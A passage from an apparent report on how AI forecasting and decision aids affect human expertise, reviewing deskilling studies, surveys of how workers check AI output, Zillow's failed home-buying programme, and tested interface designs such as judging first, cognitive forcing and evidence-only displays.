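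A Norwegian trial came closer to testing for lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (June 2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The AI was again an image-recognition tool, but from a different company. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

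| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI than before it, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Norwegian result therefore makes a lasting loss as large as the adjusted 31% fall in Poland unlikely for these doctors, but a smaller one is possible.

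The two studies are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and fade after the AI is removed, which would mean it comes from habit or effort. But the experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from their AI, so they may never have depended on it. The trial also left out polyps under 5 mm, which a less attentive doctor might miss first. For the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning over about two years could have hidden some loss of skill.

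A longer study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline. Its doctors worked both with and without AI over three years. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), which defends the study, says that the doctors who were best at detection kept their improved performance in unaided examinations. They may have learned from the AI, or just from three more years of practice.

Sánchez's (2026) review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, used the Polish study as its evidence on skill retention and treated the result as an early signal rather than an established effect. The Norwegian results make the case for lasting skill loss in colonoscopy look even weaker, though neither study provides much evidence about the effects of a decade of use.

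### What pilots and accountants forgot

Older forms of automation have had more time to erode skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

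Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these thinking tasks. This suggests that following what the automation is doing helps preserve skill, although pilots who were weaker to begin with may also have been more prone to mind wandering. The researchers had no scores from before the pilots began using automation, so they could only infer which skills had declined.

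Manual skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann tested pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The test demanded fine control, which may be why Haslbeck and Hörmann found a weakness that Casner and colleagues mostly didn't see.

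The loss of skill was clearer among a group of accountants who had used an automated system, ordinary software rather than AI, for more than ten years. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that after the system was removed, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, since the accountants now had to do the work themselves. But this was a case study of one group, with no earlier test for comparison, and some of the accountants may never have learned to do the tasks by hand.

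### Learning with a machine that gives answers

Researchers can more easily study whether AI keeps people from acquiring a skill, because they can assign beginners to learn with or without AI and test everyone a few hours later. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, with a tutoring version, or with only their books and notes, then took an exam without help. Both chatbots used GPT-4, a leading model at the time, but the researchers had instructed the tutoring version to give hints rather than answers.

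During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor's guardrails prevented this harm, since its users did about as well as the students without AI, but their large gain in practice did not carry over.

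Hints may not explain the whole difference between the two chatbots. Teachers had also supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes. The plain chatbot often got problems wrong, so students who copied its answers may have learned less partly because they were copying errors.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment on adults at work. They asked 52 software engineers to complete a short task with an unfamiliar programming library. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. According to Scientific American, the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about finding code errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

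Scores varied widely with how engineers used the assistant. Those who handed the coding to the AI, or who kept asking it to fix their errors, scored below 40% on average. Those who asked it about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% or more, as did those who requested explanations along with the code or asked the AI about code it had already written. However, only a handful of engineers used each approach, and they chose it themselves, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

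Both experiments tested people on new material almost immediately after they first saw it. The results are good evidence that AI can help someone finish a task while learning less from it, but weak evidence about how AI use affects skill over a career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports the same pattern across controlled learning experiments, but the results depend heavily on how people interact with the AI.

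Some beginners appear to learn more with AI. A retrospective study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that those who had trained with AI later performed better when working independently. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result makes sense. An AI that points to a growth while the trainee is looking at the bowel teaches the trainee what to look for, whereas a chatbot that writes the code leaves an engineer much less to notice.

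### Which forecasting skills are exposed

None of these studies tested forecasters after taking AI away. The closest evidence is the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which people searched less when they could see the AI's probability. That experiment measured effort during a short task, so the risk to forecasters' lasting skill has to be inferred from other work.

Forecasting is much more like tracking an aircraft's position without a map than like steering it by hand, and the pilots had more trouble with tracking position. Much of the skill in forecasting lies in a few habits of thought, and an AI can now do that thinking without the forecaster seeing it.

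One forecasting skill is finding a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Losing the ability to find the figures in old reports would do little harm. Choosing which past cases count as similar is harder. If a central bank cut rates at 12 of its last 40 meetings, the base rate is 30%, but if it cut at 7 of the 10 meetings that followed a fall in inflation, the more relevant figure may be 70%. An economist who only receives the finished percentage gets no practice at that choice.

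The skill of breaking a question into parts looks at least as exposed. Suppose a bill has an 80% chance of leaving committee, then a 70% chance of passing a vote, then a 90% chance of being signed. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 50%. If the president hints at a veto and the chance of signing drops to 50%, the overall chance falls to 28%. A forecaster who built the estimate knows which number to change, while one who was given only the overall figure knows to lower it but has little idea how far.

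AI help also affects updating, the skill of revising a forecast by the right amount as evidence arrives. If an AI produces a new forecast every morning, the person may never have a previous estimate of their own to revise.

People learn calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, by comparing their own forecasts with outcomes. An analyst who mostly adopts the AI's number may therefore never learn that events they would have called 90% likely happen closer to 70% of the time.

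### Slow feedback and missing apprentices

Even a forecaster who works alone is slow to learn how well calibrated they are. Suppose someone's 80% forecasts come true only 70% of the time. They would need about 64 of these forecasts before the gap was twice the typical chance variation. At one a week, that takes more than a year, plus the wait for the last questions to resolve. A decline in skill would take just as long to detect.

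A strong AI could give forecasters faster feedback. Since the best systems now forecast about as well as professionals, a forecaster could write down an estimate, compare it with the AI's the same day and investigate any large gap. But people trained this way might pick up the AI's errors along with its strengths, which would make their forecasts less useful as a check on it.

A shortage of new experts may be a bigger problem than the loss of skill among existing ones. Junior analysts have usually learned by collecting past cases, keeping timelines and drafting first estimates, all of which an AI can do in minutes. Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American that AI may take over basic early-career tasks, leaving the next generation without a grasp of the foundations. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) describes a similar disruption in Google Summer of Code, a program that brings newcomers into open-source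 software, and argues that mentors matter more as a result.

A single employer has little reason to fix this. Training a junior analyst on work an AI does better costs money now, and the analyst may take the skill to a competitor. Employers may also not notice the problem because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out, current data on AI adoption show much more about how people use existing skills than about whether they are forming new ones.

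### Practice, tests and coaching

The most commonly proposed remedy is regular work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the system turned off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov want the same for trainees. Neither letter includes a test of the idea. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

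The results for long-haul pilots are evidence that recent practice matters. But the Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations with the AI off, far more unaided practice than most employers would schedule, and their detection rate still fell. Turning AI off on some days is not enough to protect performance if AI caused the fall, and the study gives no reason to schedule unaided practice if something else did. Practice probably helps most when people try hard and find out how they did, but a doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't find out within the year.

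Forecasters can practise without AI with less risk than doctors can. If a hospital turns off its AI, its doctors may miss a cancer, whereas an economist can record an unaided forecast for practice while the bank uses the AI's. This requires only the economist's time, and it produces the record of unaided forecasts that an employer needs to detect any decline in skill.

Periodic testing shows whether people have a skill but does not by itself teach it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming site that enforces no limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them reached two major contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. Two programmers can submit equally good work on the site even if only one has learned from it. The results are consistent with the idea that qualifying rounds for the supervised contests admit people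 who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. The evidence is observational and comes from highly motivated competitors, but it supports testing people without AI rather than judging their skill from assisted work.

Forecasters are harder to test than programmers because luck has a large effect on their scores. If an analyst's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, their averages on two 50-question tests would typically differ by about 0.04 by chance. A real decline in skill that raised the average from 0.18 to 0.20 would be hidden by this variation. Subtracting a fixed benchmark's score on the same questions removes much of the effect of question difficulty. If this reduced the standard deviation to 0.1, the chance difference would fall to 0.02, which is still as large as the decline. An employer would need to use longer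 tests or pool results across a team. It could also ask analysts to explain how they chose a base rate and have an experienced forecaster mark the explanation, without waiting for the outcome.

AI that coaches instead of answering has the best experimental support, though mostly for preventing harm. Bastani and colleagues' tutor kept students from falling behind, and the engineers who asked for explanations learned more than those who asked for code. A forecasting coach could ask an analyst which past cases are comparable, point out a missing step and withhold its own probability until the end. Whether this would make analysts better forecasters is unknown. Working with the coach would also be slower, and analysts with a deadline will be tempted to ask another chatbot for a probability.

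### Skills that nobody needs any more

Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Few people mind that satellite navigation has made them worse at reading maps. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology had improved enough that surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery.

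That is one surgeon's recollection, but the argument is good. It holds when the new method also covers the emergencies for which people kept the old skill. For surgeons this took years, and in the meantime patients depended on doctors who could still operate the old way. An organisation that lets a skill disappear as soon as the AI performs well on ordinary days has not waited for the AI to cover emergencies too.

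Losing a skill to AI matters when people still need that skill to supervise the AI. An economist who reviews AI forecasts must be able to judge whether the AI chose sensible past cases, since no other check is available before the outcome. Someone using a calculator doesn't need to be good at long division, because calculators almost never make mistakes and a rough estimate catches most typing errors. Losing a skill also matters if an outage or a cyberattack could leave everyone without AI at once, or if rebuilding the skill would take longer than the organisation could wait.

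It seems safe for forecasters to give up searching archives and doing arithmetic by hand. Choosing comparable cases and breaking down a question are skills worth keeping for as long as a person can change the forecast. If an organisation finds that its analysts' changes don't improve the forecasts, it could stop asking all of them to review the AI and pay a few to forecast unaided often enough to stay good at it. Having ten analysts each look briefly at the AI's forecast once a week would cost more, and all of them might be out of practice by the time the system failed.

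## Surveys and case reports from practice

Scores show whether an expert's change improved a forecast, but rarely why the expert made it. Surveys and case reports can supply some of the reasons. A survey records how people believe they work, and a case report can trace how one decision led to the next in a single failure. Neither shows how often these behaviours and failures occur. People can also misjudge their own behaviour, like the Greek teachers who distrusted AI but deferred to its harsh marks. Case reports are biased towards large failures, because journalists write about decisions that lost half a billion dollars and ignore those that saved a few thousand.

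### What office workers say about checking AI

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly all used ChatGPT. Each participant described three real tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that they could do the task alone, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate the AI's output.

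Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of 936 usable examples (59%). The table shows how this varied with each kind of confidence when the other factors stayed the same. The last column gives a worked example for someone who would otherwise have had a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking.

| Increase of one point in | Odds of reporting critical thinking | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
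| Confidence that the AI can do the task | Halved | 43% |
| Confidence in doing the task alone | Up 30% | 66% |
| Confidence in evaluating the AI's output | Up 36% | 67% |

In the survey, people's confidence in the AI on a particular task predicted whether they thought critically about that task, but their general trust in AI did not. This fits the theory that experts check less when they expect fewer errors. However, the survey can't show that confidence causes people to check less, because people who check often may find more of the AI's mistakes and lose confidence in it.

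The survey also doesn't show that the confident workers relied on AI too much, because nobody scored the AI's output. Fifty-five participants said they had skipped critical thinking because the task was trivial. Someone who lets ChatGPT correct the grammar of a routine email without checking it is probably using their time well.

Lee and colleagues found that AI shifted people's effort from producing work to checking it. Participants said AI made it easier to recall or find information in 72% of examples. They said the same of evaluating the work in only 55% of examples, and in 16% they said evaluation took more effort than before. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to look for relevant laws found that it tended to invent information to support the argument, and that checking took up valuable time.

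Some of the checks people described would be weak protection against a bad forecast. A currency and commodities trader asked ChatGPT for trading strategies and judged whether the ideas "flowed logically", but a language model can easily write a logical case for a strategy that loses money. Another 58 participants described obstacles to checking, such as not knowing enough about the subject, and 44 said they lacked time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk being fired.

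Self-reports are a particularly doubtful measure here because some participants confused doing less work with thinking less critically. The sample was also young, with 72% under 35, and only 35 people worked in business and financial operations. The paper appeared in April 2025, so participants were describing much weaker chatbots than those of late 2026. The survey is reasonable evidence that people check less when they feel sure of the AI, but it offers little evidence about professional forecasters.

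### How forecasters describe working with AI

Skilled forecasters give more specific accounts. De Neufville, who writes the newsletter Telling the Future, said in August 2026 that an AI can do a week of de Neufville's research in half an hour. For one tournament question, an AI from the start-up Preseen read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Few human forecasters would do either for a single question.

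De Neufville now thinks judgement matters less in forecasting than it once seemed to. Forecasters often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, so an AI that can do the analysis removes part of the need for judgement. This challenges the usual case for keeping an expert involved. An economist's instinct about a rate cut may be valuable mainly because the economist has no time to study every similar past meeting.

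Human supervision can still catch some of the AI's errors, including overconfidence in its own reasoning. But de Neufville points out that people make the same kinds of errors, and expects some of the AI's other problems to be fairly easy to fix. De Neufville works with Preseen and so has an interest in AI forecasting doing well, but wrote a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

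Astral Codex Ten described using AI forecasters as a customer. FutureSearch's AI gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging but isn't evidence of accuracy, because nobody will know the answer until 2040 and all three could be making the same mistake.

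The same author then asked about a cause that their own movement supports, a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. FutureSearch put the chance at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. The author set both forecasts aside because AI forecasters are probably less reliable on such unusual questions, and admitted that this looked bad after predicting that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasts. The reason is respectable, since AI has little record on questions of this kind, but anyone could use it to ignore an unwelcome forecast.

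### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, is best known for the Zestimate, its computer estimate of a home's value. It began buying homes in 2018. Under the plan described by Parker and Putzier (2021) in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a report for the *Wall Street Journal*, an algorithm would predict what a home would be worth in a few months, and Zillow would make the owner a cash offer, do minor repairs and sell quickly. The algorithm was a machine-learning price model and had little in common with the AI forecasters of 2026.

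Zillow aimed for a profit of no more than 2%, or $8,000 on a $400,000 home, which left little room for error. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Zestimate's median error was 2% for homes already listed for sale and 6.9% for other homes. An error of 6.9% on the same $400,000 home is $27,600. These errors are for a home's current price, which is easier to estimate than its price several months later.

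Sellers probably made the problem worse by choosing which offers to accept. Suppose the algorithm values two homes at $400,000 each, but one is really worth $380,000 and the other $420,000. The owner of the $380,000 home is more likely to accept a $400,000 offer. A company can therefore make forecasts that are right on average and still overpay for the homes it buys.

Zillow at first relied on people to catch such errors. Local estate agents priced each home, and a team in Seattle vetted the offers. Zillow later cut back these checks to make offers faster, though more than 100 analysts still compared the algorithm's prices with recent sales. In February 2021 it began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets, without a pricing expert, according to *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a lawsuit by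 Zillow's investors.

That spring, Zillow's forecasts were too low. Home prices were rising so fast that it made more than twice its expected profit on resales, but its low offers left it far short of its purchase target. In June it changed the Zestimate to respond faster to recent price trends. It also started "Project Ketchup", which added as much as 7% to its offers.

Current and former employees told Parker and Putzier that Zillow's system routinely overrode the analysts who checked prices by automatically raising their figures. Some employees complained that Zillow was overpaying, but the company mostly failed to act or replied that the model was working as intended.

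Zillow bought more than 3,800 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third, just as price growth was slowing. It couldn't find enough contractors to renovate them, and the typical time between buying and selling a home rose from about 50 days in March to 84 in October. By then, two-thirds of the Zillow listings examined by analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, had asking prices below what the company had paid.

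On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. The home-buying division had lost $422 million in the third quarter, including a $304 million write-down on homes bought for more than Zillow now expected to sell them for. Zillow later reported that the division lost $881 million for the full year.

### Who or what caused the losses

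Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of home prices. Fortune (2022) similarly reported that the algorithm failed in an overheated market and that the company believed its own inflated numbers. People at Zillow and its competitors told Bloomberg Businessweek that the problem was how the company had used its software. *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), from Stanford's business school, suggests that the need for speed may keep such companies from evaluating homes carefully. The investors alleged that the price add-ons made Zillow overpay for thousands of homes while it publicly attributed its growth to better models and strong demand.

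The size of the add-on supports the investors' explanation. If the algorithm sets an offer of $400,000 to earn the planned 2% profit, Zillow expects to recover $408,000 after costs. With 7% added, Zillow pays $428,000 and loses $20,000, or about 5%, even if the forecast is right. That autumn, Barton expected to sell homes at a loss of 5–7%. But 7% was the largest add-on that former employees described, so forecasting errors may well account for part of the loss. The June change to the Zestimate could have made those errors worse by projecting that the boom would continue just as it faded.

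The market alone is a poor explanation for Zillow's loss. Its main rivals, Opendoor and Offerpad, faced the same market and reported record revenue that quarter, although they also lost money. Another competitor, Redfin, had started making more cautious offers in March.

The evidence about the add-ons comes mostly from unnamed employees and from a lawsuit. In its 2022 order, the court had to treat the investors' allegations as true when deciding whether the case could proceed. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a later order from the same court, again summarised their complaint. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision to let the investors sue as a group, according to WLF's *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026). WLF had urged the Court to take the case. None of these rulings decided what caused the losses.

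If the reporting is right, Zillow was harmed by a human override as well as by too much trust in an algorithm. Managers thought the algorithm's offers were too low and raised them, but they did so to meet a purchasing target, not because they had new information about any particular home. Some demand planners made a similar mistake when they raised sales forecasts to make sure their company had enough stock.

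The analysts who had compared each home with recent sales probably had the most useful knowledge, but they were overruled. Involving people didn't protect Zillow, because those with the final say were pursuing volume. To find out which step did the most harm, the company could compare each home's algorithm price, analyst price, final offer and eventual sale price. This is the forecast value added calculation with one extra human step.

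### What people gain from making forecasts

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), the economist and writer Tim Harford argues for human forecasting on grounds other than accuracy. Someone who has a chatbot write an essay may get an excellent essay but misses the thinking involved in drafting and redrafting it. Harford argues that people who ask an AI for a forecast lose something similar. A scenario-planning exercise, in which a group works through several possible futures, is useful partly because experts and decision makers have to think about them together.

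The main evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Harford presumes this is because good forecasting requires an open mind. Tournament forecasters commit to probabilities and then receive scores, so the finding is much weaker evidence about unscored planning exercises. It also doesn't show whether reading an AI's forecasts would have the same effect. A direct test would have some people make forecasts and others only read the AI's answers to the same questions, then compare how their political views changed.

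Political moderation is probably one of the first benefits of forecasting to disappear if an AI supplies the answer. A campaigner who has to estimate the probability of a treaty must think about what could stop it, and is later scored on the estimate. One who is given a forecast of 1% can quickly dismiss it, much as Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten did. That is a single anecdote, but it shows how little a forecast may change the mind of someone who did not help produce it.

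People can still learn from an AI forecast why an event is likely or unlikely. FutureSearch's forecast about colds came with reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that the United States doesn't routinely count cases. It also cited 212 sources, though few customers will open many of them. De Neufville argues that decision makers need to know what would make an outcome more or less likely, and that AI can answer such questions in detail when a panel of experts would be too slow and expensive. A manager who would never have hired a panel may understand more with AI than without it. The people who lose understanding are mainly those who would otherwise have done the analysis themselves.

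Someone also still has to decide what to ask. Astral Codex Ten began with a vague question about whether a project to end colds would succeed, and had to turn it into one about halving the rate of colds by 2040. Even then, the human superforecaster's answer depended on how one read the wording. An organisation that has to define success before it consults an AI still does the work of framing the question itself.

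Teams lose the benefits of discussion if an AI forecast replaces it. For example, when an AI forecasts a 70% chance of a rate cut, a bank's lending and investment teams still need to agree on what each will do if the cut doesn't come. They could use the forecast as a starting point for that discussion, or they might treat it as the answer and cancel the meeting.

Employers probably can't rely on staff to preserve these benefits unprompted. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 116 participants said they thought critically about AI output to avoid bad consequences, while only 13 mentioned improving their skills. The answers were free text, so more participants may have cared about learning without mentioning it.

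Even if the argument from process is right, it gives no reason to act on a less accurate forecast. A bank can ask its economists to forecast for the sake of the exercise and still use the AI's number. The exercise also takes time, so it makes most sense for a few important decisions. A retailer that produces thousands of sales forecasts each week would gain little from debating them one by one.

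## Tests of interfaces and workflows that keep experts thinking

Employers who want staff to keep thinking about an AI's output may have to redesign the work to require it. They can change who forecasts first, what the AI shows, or what a person must do before accepting its answer. Researchers have tested such changes mostly with doctors and people recruited online, and rarely in forecasting. The test closest to forecasting concerned psychiatric patients' risk of violence, so applying the results to forecasts takes some guesswork.

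Suppose a bank's economist has to forecast whether the central bank will cut interest rates next month. Without AI, the economist would put the chance at 40%. The bank's AI puts it at 70%, but it has treated a two-year-old speech as new. Without that mistake, its forecast would have been 55%. A good interface or workflow would lead the economist to find the mistake and still learn from the rest of the AI's evidence.

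### Judging before or after the AI

An economist who sees the AI's 70% forecast first may never notice anything odd. If they write down their own estimate of 40% beforehand, they have a 30-point gap to explain and may find the speech while looking for the reason.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared showing 70 American doctors an AI's analysis before they gave their own answer with showing it afterwards. The doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, a model far behind those of late 2026. They averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they answered first and then revised, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The AI alone scored 87%.

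The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers that matter most to a patient, and that difference was significant. They were also slightly faster, taking 631 seconds a case instead of 688. The time difference grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, all in the group that answered first.

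The trial appears to favour seeing the AI's answer first, but the AI was much better than the doctors and the researchers planted no errors in its advice. Anything that moved doctors towards the AI was therefore likely to raise their scores. The main reason for doctors to make their own judgement first is to catch the AI's mistakes, and they had few to catch in this trial.

The AI's second opinions were not independent either. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers in with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own analysis included all three of the doctor's first diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, and 3% when the AI had.

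Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much harm this copying can do. They gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight AI models, with and without a doctor's notes. When the notes left out the right diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model, lost almost nothing. Good notes raised the models' scores by 20.4 points, partly because the models could copy the right diagnosis from them.

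If the economist mentions the 40% to an AI, its answer may therefore drift towards that figure, and the economist may mistake the agreement for confirmation. The economist can easily avoid this by asking in a fresh conversation that leaves out the 40%.

Experts who judge first may discount an AI forecast that disagrees with theirs, even when the AI is independent. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when these matched their own judgement. An economist who has committed to 40% may dismiss the AI's 70% as an error without opening the transcript. The bank could require a written reason for the gap before it accepts the final forecast.

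### Forcing a pause

That requirement would be a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they see or accept AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a test by Zana Buçinca and colleagues with about 200 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. The researchers simulated an AI whose suggestions were right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking a button, giving their own answer, or waiting 30 seconds.

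| Help | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion and explanation after a forcing step | 57% | 27% |

The three forcing steps worked about equally well. They made people more than three times as likely to find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions.

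Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, apparently because it made people doubt good advice as well as bad. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. This threshold is rough because the five-point loss may be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing can become harmful as the AI improves.

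The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard (a trait psychologists call need for cognition). With forcing, they followed wrong suggestions 57% of the time instead of 77%. Among the other participants, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which could be chance. But those who enjoyed thinking also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the plain ones, while the others rated the two about the same. One reason for such dislike, given in Communications of the ACM, is that people prefer to avoid mental effort in a wide range of tasks, as Louise David and colleagues found in a review of more than 100 studies. Expert forecasters probably enjoy thinking more than most people, so forcing may both help and annoy them.

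Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites the experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused among 373 participants. The steps were least helpful to the participants who least enjoyed thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and warns that doctors may tire of frequent alerts.

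For the rate forecast, the bank's software could hide the 70% until the economist enters a probability and one reason for it. That might take a minute or two. An economist who makes 50 forecasts a week would probably start typing anything to get past the screen, so the bank should require this step only for forecasts on which a lot of money depends.

### Explanations, confidence figures and raw evidence

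Designers have to decide whether to show an explanation when the economist opens the AI's forecast. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. An explanation of the 70% might help if it points to the speech, because the economist can check the date in seconds. If it claims that central banks usually cut rates after inflation falls this far, the economist has to find and compare past cases to check it, which is much of the work of making the forecast.

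Explanations can also make experts more willing to accept an AI's mistakes. Bokov and colleagues describe a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another study they cite, explanations written by a language model made doctors agree more with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained errors. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, so the economist could check every step of its argument for 70% and still miss the speech.

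Designers can instead show part of the solution and let people work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two such experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 corrected short texts. Partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation. According to *AI Watchdog*, however, showing the complete solution worked even better, so making people do more of the work is not always the best way to get them to check an answer.

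*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared different parts of an AI's output in experiments at Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were factually accurate. A separate AI, which searched the web, judged 87.7% correctly, compared with 75.1% for a typical participant. But the AI was right only about 60% of the time on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The researchers focused on these sentences, giving nine groups different kinds of AI help and a tenth group none.

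People without help judged 69.3% of the difficult sentences correctly. Those who saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it picked from web pages reached 73.3%, and no other kind of help raised accuracy significantly. The next table shows why.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
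| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with only a confidence figure also made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, even though the figures were fairly well calibrated. Many participants seem to have treated "65%" as support for the verdict, though they could have read it as a warning.

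The advantage of showing evidence alone is fragile. Because the researchers tested nine kinds of help, there was roughly a one in ten chance that at least one would look this good by luck. The advantage also disappeared with practice. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, the accuracy of those working without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Evidence no longer helped on the difficult ones, and the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate than no help. Professional forecasters start with more skill than these participants, so evidence may help them less and a verdict may reduce their accuracy more.

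In the rate example, an evidence display would show the economist the speech, the inflation report and a list of past meetings, but not the AI's 70% forecast. The economist would see the date on the speech but would still not see evidence the AI had failed to collect. Withholding the forecast makes less sense when the AI is the better forecaster. Jain and colleagues' participants were more accurate than the AI on the difficult sentences, so they lost little by not seeing its verdict. With a strong AI, the bank could show the evidence first and the 70% after the economist has made a forecast, although none of these experiments tested that order on a forecast.

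A warning about a particular case may work better when it comes from other AI systems. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 doctors with training in AI to work through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. They planted serious errors in the advice for three cases. One group of doctors saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three different models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9).

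This is good evidence that a simple display can help professionals while adding little reading time. But the doctors received both kinds of information, so the trial can't show which one helped. Planted errors should also be easy for other models to catch, whereas Spiro's comparison of three older models showed that forecasting models share many of their errors. If all three checking models had also mistaken the old speech for a new one, the light beside the 70% would be green.

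### Flagging a question or recommending an answer

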